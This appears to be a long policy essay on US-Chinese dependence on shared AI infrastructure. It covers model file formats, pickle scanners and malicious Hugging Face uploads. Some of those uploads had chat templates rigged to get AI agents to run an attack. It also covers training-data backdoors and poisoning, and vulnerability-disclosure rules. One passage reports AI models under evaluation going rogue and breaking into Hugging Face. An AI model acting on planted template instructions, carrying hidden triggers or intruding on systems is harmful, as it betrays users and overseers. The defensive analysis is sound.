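Hugging Face released Safetensors in 2022 as a replacement. A Safetensors file starts with a description of its contents, followed by raw numbers. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 two-byte numbers, for example, the description gives the table's name, its shape, the type of number and its position in the data, such as bytes 0 to 2,000,000. The loader copies those bytes into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't insert one. Safetensors works with Baidu's PaddlePaddle as well as with PyTorch and TensorFlow.

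Before Hugging Face made safetensors its default format, two consultants from Trail of Bits, a New York security company, spent a week examining the code in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) names EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, as the client. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face ordered the audit with EleutherAI and Stability AI, an image-generation company. EleutherAI didn't mention who paid. The three organisations agreed to publish the full results.

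The auditors reported ten problems, rated none as high severity, and found no critical flaw that would let a model file run code. The most notable was that the loader ignored anything after the last table of numbers. The auditors used this gap to build files that were valid both as Safetensors models and as ZIP archives or PDF documents. Some of these files could load as different models in different programs.

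Hugging Face changed the loader to reject any file with extra data at the end, and it resolved eight of the other problems. It withdrew one fix, a ban on empty tables, because PyTorch produces models that contain them. It only added a warning to the tool that converts pickle models to Safetensors, because the tool has to open the pickle file first. Dahlgren and colleagues caution that a week's audit can't find everything, but the audit benefits every developer who installs the corrected loader, including those in China.

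The Linux Foundation took over the trademark, code repository and governance of Safetensors when the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Two Hugging Face engineers still lead the project, but it now has a written procedure for anyone to become a maintainer. An engineer at Alibaba, or a patient attacker like Jia Tan, could therefore earn the authority to approve changes to the format that most American developers use.

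Neutral ownership of Safetensors has become more important since Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Without neutral ownership, Chinese developers who already depend on Nvidia for CUDA would have depended on it for the file format too. Hugging Face and PyTorch's developers are also working to let PyTorch itself save models as Safetensors, which would remove one of the main reasons people still use pickle.

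### Checking the pickle files that remain

Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle file. Many of these also offered a Safetensors copy, but people downloaded the repositories with only pickle files more than 400 million times a month.

Newer models use pickle less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The studies covered different sets of models, so comparing them makes the change look faster than it was. Old pickle files also stay on the hub long after their authors have stopped working on them.

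One defence is a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list. PyTorch's developers made theirs the default in version 2.6. This loader contained the flaw that Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba found, and it also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained a model the loader would refuse. Some maintainers of other libraries have responded by switching it off, which leaves their users unprotected.

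PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of what to allow for each library that produces models. It reads the library's source code to work out which kinds of object the library's models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user opens a model, PickleBall blocks anything not on the list. In tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones, or 79.8%. Most of the 51 harmless models it failed to load were YOLO models, a popular family for recognising objects in images.

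Scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, mainly checks the names of the functions in the file. This is unreliable because a harmless model and a malicious one may call the same function for different purposes. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, follows the file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then assesses what each function would be used for.

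| Tool | What it does | Harmless models blocked or flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall (2025) | Blocks functions that the model's library doesn't need | 51 of 252 (20.2%) | 0 of 84 |
| PickleScan | Checks the names of functions | 177 of 706 (25.1%) | None among those it could read |
| DITTO (2026) | Traces the instructions and judges their purpose | 0.7% of 959, on average | 0 of 92 |

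False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are rare, and users who see many false alarms learn to ignore warnings. Suppose one pickle model in 1,000 is malicious and a scanner catches them all. Among 10,000 models, a scanner with PickleScan's false alarm rate would flag the 10 malicious ones and about 2,500 harmless ones. With DITTO's rate, it would flag about 70 harmless ones. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the popular pickle models "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues treated all 21 as harmless in their tests.

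The perfect detection rates may overstate how reliably scanners catch malicious models. The 92 malicious models were not a random sample, and even if they had been, finding all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 3%. Attackers can also test new files against a public scanner until one gets through. PickleScan could not read files that the attacker had packaged in an unusual way, though PyTorch would still open them.

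Avoiding pickle doesn't guarantee safety either. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in model-loading software, each of which let a model run code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a framework that describes models in a data format rather than pickle. A file of weights also needs separate code that tells the computer how to use the numbers, and that code can be malicious.

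The same team, from the Polytechnic University of Milan, later built a tool that ignores the file's format and monitors what the model does to the computer. A normal model makes a small, predictable set of requests to the operating system, so a request outside that set is suspicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports no missed attacks and no false alarms in tests on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from earlier research. But the team looked only for attacks on the computer, and deliberately left out models trained to give bad answers.

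### Five repositories out of 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). All five used GGUF, the usual format for running a language model on a personal computer.

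Four of the five had "Qwen" in their names, but none came from Alibaba. These four accounted for 1,970 of the downloads, or 81%, according to figures in ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The attackers used Qwen's popularity to attract downloads and advertised the models as "uncensored" versions, without the original's refusals. They advertised one repository as "qwen3.8", but it contained the same small Qwen3 model as two of the others.

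Checking hashes against Alibaba's originals would not have exposed these files. Every adapted model has a different hash from the model it is based on, so a harmless adaptation fails the check too. A person who downloads an adapted Qwen model has to trust whoever adapted it.

Two of the files carried a Windows program that lets an attacker control the computer. The attacker had attached it after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. Hugging Face had closed the same gap in Safetensors three years earlier, after the audit. All five models also had an altered chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. The attacker used the altered templates to try to get a user, or an AI agent with permission to run commands, to start the attack. Opening the file did no harm by itself. Safetensors models have chat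 templates too, in a separate file, so switching formats would not stop this part of the attack.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert. Düzgün found the larger campaign four days after its account created the repositories, on the same day that the attacker activated the templates. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But KIberblick found that Ollama, another service for downloading models, still offered one of the files, which had 173 downloads there. Its staff identified the file by its SHA-256 hash without downloading the model. Alibaba's staff could search ModelScope, which Düzgün did not scan, for the same hashes.

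Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this rate includes only the attacks that Düzgün's method could find. The Next Web (2026) reported that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models for Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is more than 1% of the models. Scanners often flag harmless pickle files, so many of those warnings are probably false. The number of malicious models on Hugging Face is therefore uncertain by a factor of thousands.

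### What Hugging Face checked after a break-in

Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that AI models OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An intruder who could alter popular models there might reach millions of users in one step.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users run on the site). It was more definite about its own software, saying it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. A company can compare its packages with its own source code, but it has no such reference for millions of models that other people uploaded, so it has to rely on records of who changed which file.

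Hugging Face published this statement within days, while it was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' data. In August Dubach (2026) pointed out that although the company had found no unauthorised change in any software it released, the intruders might still have been able to make one. Users can also check for themselves whether a file has changed. For example, a bank that recorded the hash of its Qwen file in June can download the file again and compare the hashes.

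The investigation depended on a Chinese model. Hugging Face's engineers had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse and first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the attack data. The engineers then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines so that none of the attack data or login details left the company. Nothing suggests that the model had learned to overlook certain evidence, but if it had, neither running it locally nor reading its weights would have revealed this.

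### Backdoors that a model learns in training

A language model learns its behaviour during training, when a program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the model gets better at predicting its training text. If some of that text shows a particular phrase leading to a particular response, the model learns that pattern too. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until the phrase appears. Because the model file contains only numbers, a reviewer can't point to a line that holds the backdoor, the way Freund eventually could with XZ Utils.

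Publishers can sign model files as they sign packages, but neither a signature nor a hash can reveal a backdoor that a model learned before release. If somebody poisoned the text Alibaba used to train Qwen, Alibaba's engineers would sign the finished model in good faith, and the signature and hash would both be correct. When LiteLLM's release system signed a malicious version, Singh could at least compare it with the public source code.

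Outsiders can't make that comparison for Qwen without its training data, and even with it, they would have to repeat the training at enormous cost. The resulting weights would probably still differ slightly, and so produce a different hash, because chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. Meta and Alibaba could compare hashes to check each other's builds of PyTorch but not each other's models.

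Testing helps only if the tester happens to use the right phrase. If the trigger is three words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Trying them all at 1,000 per second would take almost 4,000 years. Researchers have more efficient methods, such as looking for unusual activity inside the model, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove there isn't one.

Lohn's *Poison in the Well*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that contamination in a ready-made model is "easy to hide and hard to spot". A backdoor in a Chinese base model could end up in an American product built on it, such as Cursor's Composer.

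### How few documents it takes

An attacker can poison a model without access to a laboratory, because developers collect much of their training text from public websites. Larger training sets would be harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text. A model trained on 20 times as much text would then take 20 times as many documents to poison.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so the largest received more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers added to this text 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught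 the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain marker appeared.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not reliably with 100. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of documents mattered far more than their share of the text, so a larger training set gave little protection.

The experiment has important limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 have, and the researchers did not know whether the pattern would continue in larger models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little damage. Teaching a model to put subtle flaws into the code it writes, or to drop its safeguards on command, may take more documents. The researchers also put the poison directly into the training text, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the filters that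 developers use to remove junk.

Even so, the result weakens the case for judging models by the nationality of their developers. A person in any country could publish 250 documents on the web, and American and Chinese developers might both collect them. A developer could then be a victim of the attack without knowing it.

### What the two countries can't verify

The engineers in San Francisco and Hangzhou who both use the Qwen model can choose Safetensors files, which hold no code. They can also compare the hashes of the weights on Hugging Face and ModelScope to see whether Alibaba gave foreigners a different version. But they can't find out what text Alibaba trained the model on, whether anybody poisoned that text, or how the model would respond to a phrase that nobody has tried. A Chinese company that downloads an American open-weight model has the same problem.

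Alibaba couldn't guarantee that its models have no backdoors, even if it wanted to. Its engineers know where the training data came from, but they could have missed a few hundred poisoned documents among billions. If either the Chinese or the American government promised never to plant a backdoor in its country's models, the other couldn't confirm this by inspecting the weights.

Americans are probably more exposed to this danger, because developers who want an open model often choose a Chinese one. The reverse is true of CUDA, which probably exposes Chinese users more, but users have more ways to contain a model. A company can run either on a machine with no internet connection, and it can also deny a model permission to run commands or have programmers review the code the model writes.

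A company could also give the same task to a Chinese model and an American one and investigate any disagreement. This would work best if the models' faults were independent, as when Meta and Alibaba rebuild the same package on separate machines. But two models trained on the same public websites may have learned from the same poisoned documents, and could then give the same wrong answer.

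## Whether governments want flaws in shared code fixed

An ordinary vulnerability in PyTorch is easier to fix than a backdoor in a model, because once the faulty line is found, anyone with the source code can correct it. But a government that learns of the flaw before the maintainers do can use it to break into a rival's computers, so it may prefer that nobody fixes it. A flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about is called a zero-day. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, describes zero-days as a "strategic resource" in the competition between the United States and China.

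### From discovery to public fix

Suppose the engineer in Hangzhou finds a flaw in vLLM that would let an attacker take over a server. Under coordinated disclosure, she writes privately to vLLM's maintainers, who reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a fix. They get the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue, an international list of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. They may warn some distributors a few days ahead. Then they release the fixed version and publish an advisory that credits her. Users stay at risk until they install the new version.

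A government may learn of the flaw before it is fixed. Its own hackers may have found it before the researcher did. Her employer may have to report it to a ministry, or spies may read the email of a company on the early-warning list. Open-source maintainers also sometimes put a correction into the public source code days or weeks before they release a finished version, and anyone who watches the changes closely can work out what was wrong.

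The value of learning about a flaw early depends on how long the repair takes. *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, cites an estimate of nine days between reporting a flaw and patching it in 2018 and 2019 (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). A ministry that heard about such a flaw on the second day would have a week to exploit it.

### The American process

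American agencies that learn of a new flaw are supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials weigh the agencies' interests, or "equities", and decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying or police work. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless an agency has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation. If officials decide to disclose the flaw, they try to tell the maker within seven working days. If they keep it, they reconsider the decision every year.

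The policy has a large exception for agreements with foreign governments or private companies, which can limit what officials disclose. An agency that buys a flaw from a broker, for example, may have promised not to reveal it. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws secret for use against very capable opponents it might otherwise never detect.

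The US government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the first official count to become public, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025. Officials had already reviewed ten of those flaws in earlier years, so they had apparently withheld them for a time. The count did not include flaws the government was still withholding, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it discloses.

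### China's two-day rule

China requires companies to repair and report flaws in their products under the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which three government bodies issued in July 2021 and which took effect that September. Duan and Xie describe the duties in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, written for clients of the Chinese law firm Han Kun. A company that provides hardware or software must check a suspected flaw immediately, repair it promptly and report it "within two days" to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. If the flaw is in a component from someone else, the company must also notify that upstream provider. A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or causes serious harm by it, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000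 to $70,000).

Researchers may not publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it, unless they agree on early publication with the provider and the authorities. They also may not pass unpublished details "to overseas organizations or individuals other than to the network product provider". Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba could therefore tell PyTorch's developers about the flaw he found, but not an unrelated American security company.

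| | American process (2017) | Chinese provisions (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Government agencies | Companies that provide hardware or software |
| What triggers it | An agency learns of a new, unpublished flaw | A company learns of a flaw in its product |
| Deadline | Five working days for agencies to respond; seven, where possible, to disclose after a decision | Two days to report to the ministry |
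| What happens to the flaw | Officials tell the maker or keep it, with a yearly review | The company must repair it and tell any upstream provider |
| Main exception or limit | Agreements with partners may prevent disclosure | Before publication, the only foreigners who may be told are the product's providers |

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how far the two-day duty extends. Duan and Xie's table applies it only to product providers, while companies that only operate a network must repair flaws and other people are "encouraged" to report them. Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, also applies the deadline to network operators, and Cary and Del Rosso extend it to flaws in products that a company uses. The difference may not matter much for Alibaba, because it sells cloud services that include PyTorch and so probably counts as a provider when it finds a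 flaw there.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington research group, said in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that the Chinese rule wrote some principles of responsible disclosure into law. He objected most to the requirement to report flaws within two days. Katie Moussouris, who helped establish the practice of paying outsiders for vulnerability reports, warned that if a government collects unrepaired flaws, other governments will try to steal them. She was even more worried that other countries would copy the rule. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

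The rule also conflicts with the confidential early warnings that open-source projects give. Huawei promised Xen's developers confidentiality in 2015. A Chinese company that made the same promise today and sold a product built on Xen would apparently have two days to tell the ministry about a flaw they disclosed to it. Maintainers therefore have to consider whether a warning to Chinese users will also reach the Chinese government.

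Microsoft has already acted on this concern by ceasing to give some Chinese security firms sample attack code before its fixes come out, Bloomberg reported in August 2025. The restriction applied to firms in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to their governments. Those firms would instead receive a written description when Microsoft released the fix. The change followed attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software. Microsoft attributed the attacks partly to Chinese groups, but nobody has publicly proved that an advance warning leaked.

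Chinese officials have since added to the system without repealing the 2021 duty. In November 2026, 18 services that collect vulnerability reports signed a code of conduct organised by the ministry's platform, according to TMTPost's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). The code of conduct covers how the services register, manage their users and handle flaws from collection to publication.

A proposed cybercrime law would go much further. The police ministry published a draft in January 2026 that would forbid unauthorised "discovery, collection, and publication" of product vulnerabilities, according to Nie's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (2026). Anyone testing a network's security would need permission from the authorities or the network's operator, and would have to notify the police five working days ahead, as Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) also notes. Nie expects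 the law to pass by late 2027 and thinks it would give the state first access to new flaws. The rule on testing seems aimed at live networks, so it might not affect an engineer who only reads PyTorch's code, but the ban on unauthorised discovery could, depending on what the final text counts as authorisation.

### What happened after Log4Shell

Log4j is a Java package that programmers use to record what their software does. Millions of programs contain it, often because other code they use depends on it. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. An attacker could take control of a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. The flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, received the highest possible severity score.

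Apache's volunteers began work on a fix. In early December Chen wrote again to warn them that people were discussing the flaw in Chinese chat groups. Attack code appeared publicly on 9 December. Apache released a corrected version on the 10th, and released more as researchers found further problems. The American company Cloudflare later found signs of attacks from 1 December, so somebody else knew of the flaw at least nine days before the fix.

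China's industry ministry said it learned of the Log4Shell flaw on 9 December, from another organisation. Two weeks later, Chinese newspapers reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly. Alibaba Cloud said that its engineer had followed normal practice by writing to Apache, and that it had not realised early enough how serious the flaw was.

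People who think the rivals already cooperate can point to Chen, an employee of a Chinese company who reported one of the worst flaws in years to an American organisation, which repaired it for everyone. Zhou later did the same for PyTorch despite the reporting rule. Critics of Beijing cite Alibaba's penalty. If the company had met the two-day deadline, the ministry would have known of Log4Shell by 26 November, two weeks before the fix. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the episode, worried in 2022 that such a window would let the Chinese government exploit flaws before anybody could repair them.

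The ministry punished Alibaba for failing to report the flaw to it, not for telling Apache, which the provisions allow. Cary and Del Rosso take the case as a sign that companies must report flaws even in other people's code. The sanction is weak evidence for that reading, because suspension from a partnership is not among the penalties for providers that Duan and Xie list. But it does show what the ministry expects, and a Chinese engineer's managers are likely to comply whether or not a court would make them.

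### Where the Chinese reports go

In covering Senator Cotton's letter, Cybersecurity Dive therefore had good reason to raise the possibility that Chinese companies must tell Beijing about flaws before fixing them. It is harder to establish what Beijing does with the reports.

Cary and Del Rosso traced how reports of flaws move through official channels. The industry ministry's platform must share its data with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC distributes reports from its own, older database to partner organisations. One partner is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is a company that has worked for the Chinese military and has links to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. An intelligence officer could thus obtain one of Alibaba's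 reports without asking the company for it.

Some flaws go directly to the Ministry of State Security, which has its own vulnerability database. In 2023 the database had 151 companies as technical partners. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership conditions that these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. The 2021 provisions also encourage the public to report flaws to this database, according to Duan and Xie's table, which lists the database under the name of the China Information Security Assessment Center.

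There is also some evidence that the Chinese government uses the flaws it learns about. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the intelligence service seemed to delay publishing serious flaws in its database when Chinese hackers were exploiting them. Files leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mention a request to the police ministry for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the files, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for that ministry. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by a commission that advises the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

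Most of this evidence concerns the intelligence service's own database and a contest, not the compulsory reports. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days after the 2021 rule and considered the rule a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* argues that the rule helps sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws, but infers this from the laws and institutions involved. The public evidence does not trace any flaw from a company's compulsory report to a spy's attack. But it does show that intelligence officers could get such reports and have used similar ones, so a cautious maintainer should assume they will do so again.

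The platform may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can see the reports, they can write rules that detect an attack before a fix exists, an advantage their American competitors lack. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that the companies have this access, but they did find that the ministry helps mobile app makers fix flaws.

Foreign companies seem to have gained less. CNCERT/CC's public database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign manufacturer that reported its own flaws to the ministry said it received none of the reports others had made about its products, and heard less from Chinese researchers than before. American policy had also reduced reporting from China. Cary and Del Rosso cite an earlier Atlantic Council study which found that Chinese companies reported significantly fewer flaws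 after the United States put them on the Entity List.

### When a government gains by disclosing

Both governments have endorsed a United Nations norm in favour of responsible vulnerability reporting, but a spy agency that finds a flaw still has reasons to keep it secret. A simple model shows when fixing the flaw would leave the agency's country better off.

Suppose an American agency finds a vulnerability in PyTorch. Let V be the value of using it against others, L the loss to the United States if someone else finds it and attacks Americans, and r the chance that this happens. Keeping the flaw secret is worth V minus the expected loss, r × L. If the agency discloses it and everyone installs the fix, both the value and the loss are zero, so the United States gains by disclosing when r × L is greater than V.

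With V = 4 and L = 20, disclosure is the better choice once r exceeds 4/20, or 0.2. The loss, L, is large because American companies use PyTorch so widely. If they moved to another framework and L fell to 5, r would have to exceed 0.8.

| Chance that someone else finds and uses the flaw | Expected loss if L = 20 | Better choice | Expected loss if L = 5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | Keep | 0.25 | Keep |
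| 15% | 3 | Keep | 0.75 | Keep |
| 25% | 5 | Disclose | 1.25 | Keep |
| 50% | 10 | Disclose | 2.5 | Keep |

A country that stops using shared code loses much of its reason to help fix flaws in it. Its rival, still running the code, would want a flaw fixed as much as ever but might not know it exists. The flaw might even become more valuable to the country that left, which could exploit it with little danger to its own companies.

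The agency in this example also ignores Chinese losses. If China would lose another 20 in a criminal attack, and the two governments counted both countries' losses, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. At a 15% chance of discovery, the American agency would keep a flaw that the two countries together would be better off fixing, even before counting the harm to China from the agency's use of the flaw. In such cases, cooperation in Keohane's sense would lead to a fix that harmony would not.

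The model leaves out several things. The danger continues after disclosure because many users install the fix late. An agency can also use a flaw for a year and then disclose it. And the people who decide whether to disclose may weigh V and L differently from the country as a whole, since a spy agency benefits from V while hospitals and banks bear most of L.

Another omission is the theft of attack code, which can cause harm even if nobody rediscovers the flaw it uses. The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the agency's attack code, known as EternalBlue, and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many users had not installed it. In May the WannaCry worm, which the United States blames on North Korea, used the code to disable computers in British hospitals and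 in Chinese universities and petrol stations.

The model also does not fit a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, which needed a secret key. For that backdoor, r was close to zero, and having more people search for ordinary flaws would not have persuaded its author to give it up.

A company that follows China's two-day rule also repairs the flaw or tells the upstream provider, so officials can use the flaw only for the days or weeks before the fix. Slower repairs give them more time to use it, so an intelligence service has a reason to welcome delay even if it never asks for one.

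### How often two people find the same flaw

In 2017, two American studies tried to measure rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of RAND examined about 200 zero-days that a private group had collected. They estimated that outsiders find and publish 5.7% of such a collection within a year. The flaws survived for 6.9 years on average. In the model, a 5.7% chance gives an expected loss of 1.14, well below the value of 4, so an agency would keep the flaw.

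Herr, Schneier and Morris at Harvard estimated a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They studied more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library, and counted how often different people had reported the same one. They estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. At those rates the expected loss is 3 to 4, which makes the choice nearly even.

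The results differ partly because the researchers studied different flaws. Ablon and Bogart's collection belonged to experts who wanted flaws that would stay secret, while the other study included bugs in popular browsers, which many people report for a reward. Neither study measured r exactly. When a second finder reports a flaw, it gets fixed and nobody is attacked, so r may be lower than the rate of rediscovery. But neither study could count the flaws that foreign intelligence services found and kept secret.

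Both estimates also cover a period when people did most of the searching. If each of ten independent teams has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 18%, just below the threshold in the example. With 50 teams, it is 64%. If AI tools raise each team's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one of ten teams finds the flaw is 40%.

### Flaws found by AI

In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By comparison, the 1,190 Chinese researchers in Cary and Del Rosso's calculation had to supply at least 1,955 flaws of any severity in a year.

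Chinese companies are building similar tools. In June the security company 360 presented an AI system that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the "Chinese Mythos". It had found 3,432 flaws, and the government had confirmed 105 of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026). Zhou said it was 20% to 30% behind American models. In 2017, according to Cary and Del Rosso, the company's chief executive called vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

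These totals show that AI has made searching much faster, but they don't measure how often two searchers find the same flaw. Researchers could measure that by running an American and a Chinese model on the same version of PyTorch. If the American model found 100 real flaws and the Chinese one found 40 of them, the overlap would be 40%, twice the highest Harvard estimate. Models trained on the same public code and past bug reports would probably overlap more.

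AI can also make a flaw less valuable to keep. An agency that can easily find another needs this one less, and a maintainer with a similar tool may soon fix it. If V fell from 4 to 1 while L stayed at 20, the threshold would drop to 0.05, or 5%, and even RAND's old estimate of 5.7% would be high enough to justify disclosure. But an agency that expects to lose a flaw soon might hurry to use it.

### Who had Mythos first

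Most of the organisations known to have received early access to Mythos are American. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, none of which is Chinese. The list covers only some of the first 50 or so partners and none of the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The unlisted organisations are unlikely to include a Chinese company, because Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services since September 2025.

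Alibaba and Huawei belong to foundations that the Linux Foundation runs, but there is no evidence that membership gave them access to Mythos. Nvidia's participation may matter more to Chinese users, because Nvidia can use Mythos to search CUDA's closed code for flaws and send any fixes to customers in both countries.

Anthropic used Mythos to scan thousands of open-source projects. Chinese users can benefit without having the model, because the projects' fixes reach them through the usual mirrors. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing. It also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to Apache, which maintains Log4j, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. The Linux Foundation added that Mythos can propose workable patches as well as find flaws.

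The partners still have an advantage, because they can protect their own systems while a fix is being prepared. Chinese critics could reasonably ask what the US government learns in the meantime, since Anthropic says it worked closely with American officials before expanding the programme. No American law requires Anthropic to hand over every flaw within two days, but they can't see what it shares voluntarily.

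China may in turn restrict exports of its own tools for finding flaws. According to the Russian security news site SecurityLab, two ministries proposed in October 2026 to limit exports of technology that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities. The draft would exempt technology already public through research papers or open-source code, and officials said offering a model to foreigners over the internet would not count as exporting it. A Chinese engineer could probably still report to PyTorch a flaw that such a tool had found, because the draft covers the technology for finding flaws.

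Repairs are now the slowest step. Anthropic wrote in May that progress depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws that AI finds. If a project receives 50 valid reports a week and can fix 30, it will have 200 unrepaired flaws after ten weeks. Some of the people who reported those flaws may work for companies that must also tell a ministry about them within two days. Giving maintainers money and engineers would shorten the time any government has to exploit the flaws it knows about.

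## Whether both countries will keep using the same code

Giving PyTorch's maintainers more money and engineers protects people in both countries only while both use PyTorch. If Chinese developers moved to Huawei's framework, or if American law stopped PyTorch's developers from working with them, a fix made in the United States would not protect developers in China. American law currently allows the joint work. Chinese companies are building substitutes for American software while also improving the originals.

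### Why export controls do not cover open source

The US Commerce Department controls exports of both goods and information through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An engineer can therefore export technology by explaining it over the telephone. But under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software is "published", and no longer subject to the EAR, once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, and Americans then need no licence to share it, even with a company their government distrusts.

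Whether software qualifies depends on the freedom to pass it on, not on its price. PyTorch qualifies because its licence lets anyone copy and redistribute it. Nvidia also lets people download CUDA for free, but it limits what they may redistribute, so CUDA probably doesn't qualify.

The section has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine tool make a gun. Developers whose project includes non-standard cryptography may have to take an extra step, according to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*. The foundation adds that bringing published software under the EAR would be a major policy change, and that it knows of no discussion of one. It also says that European Union rules contain a similar exclusion.

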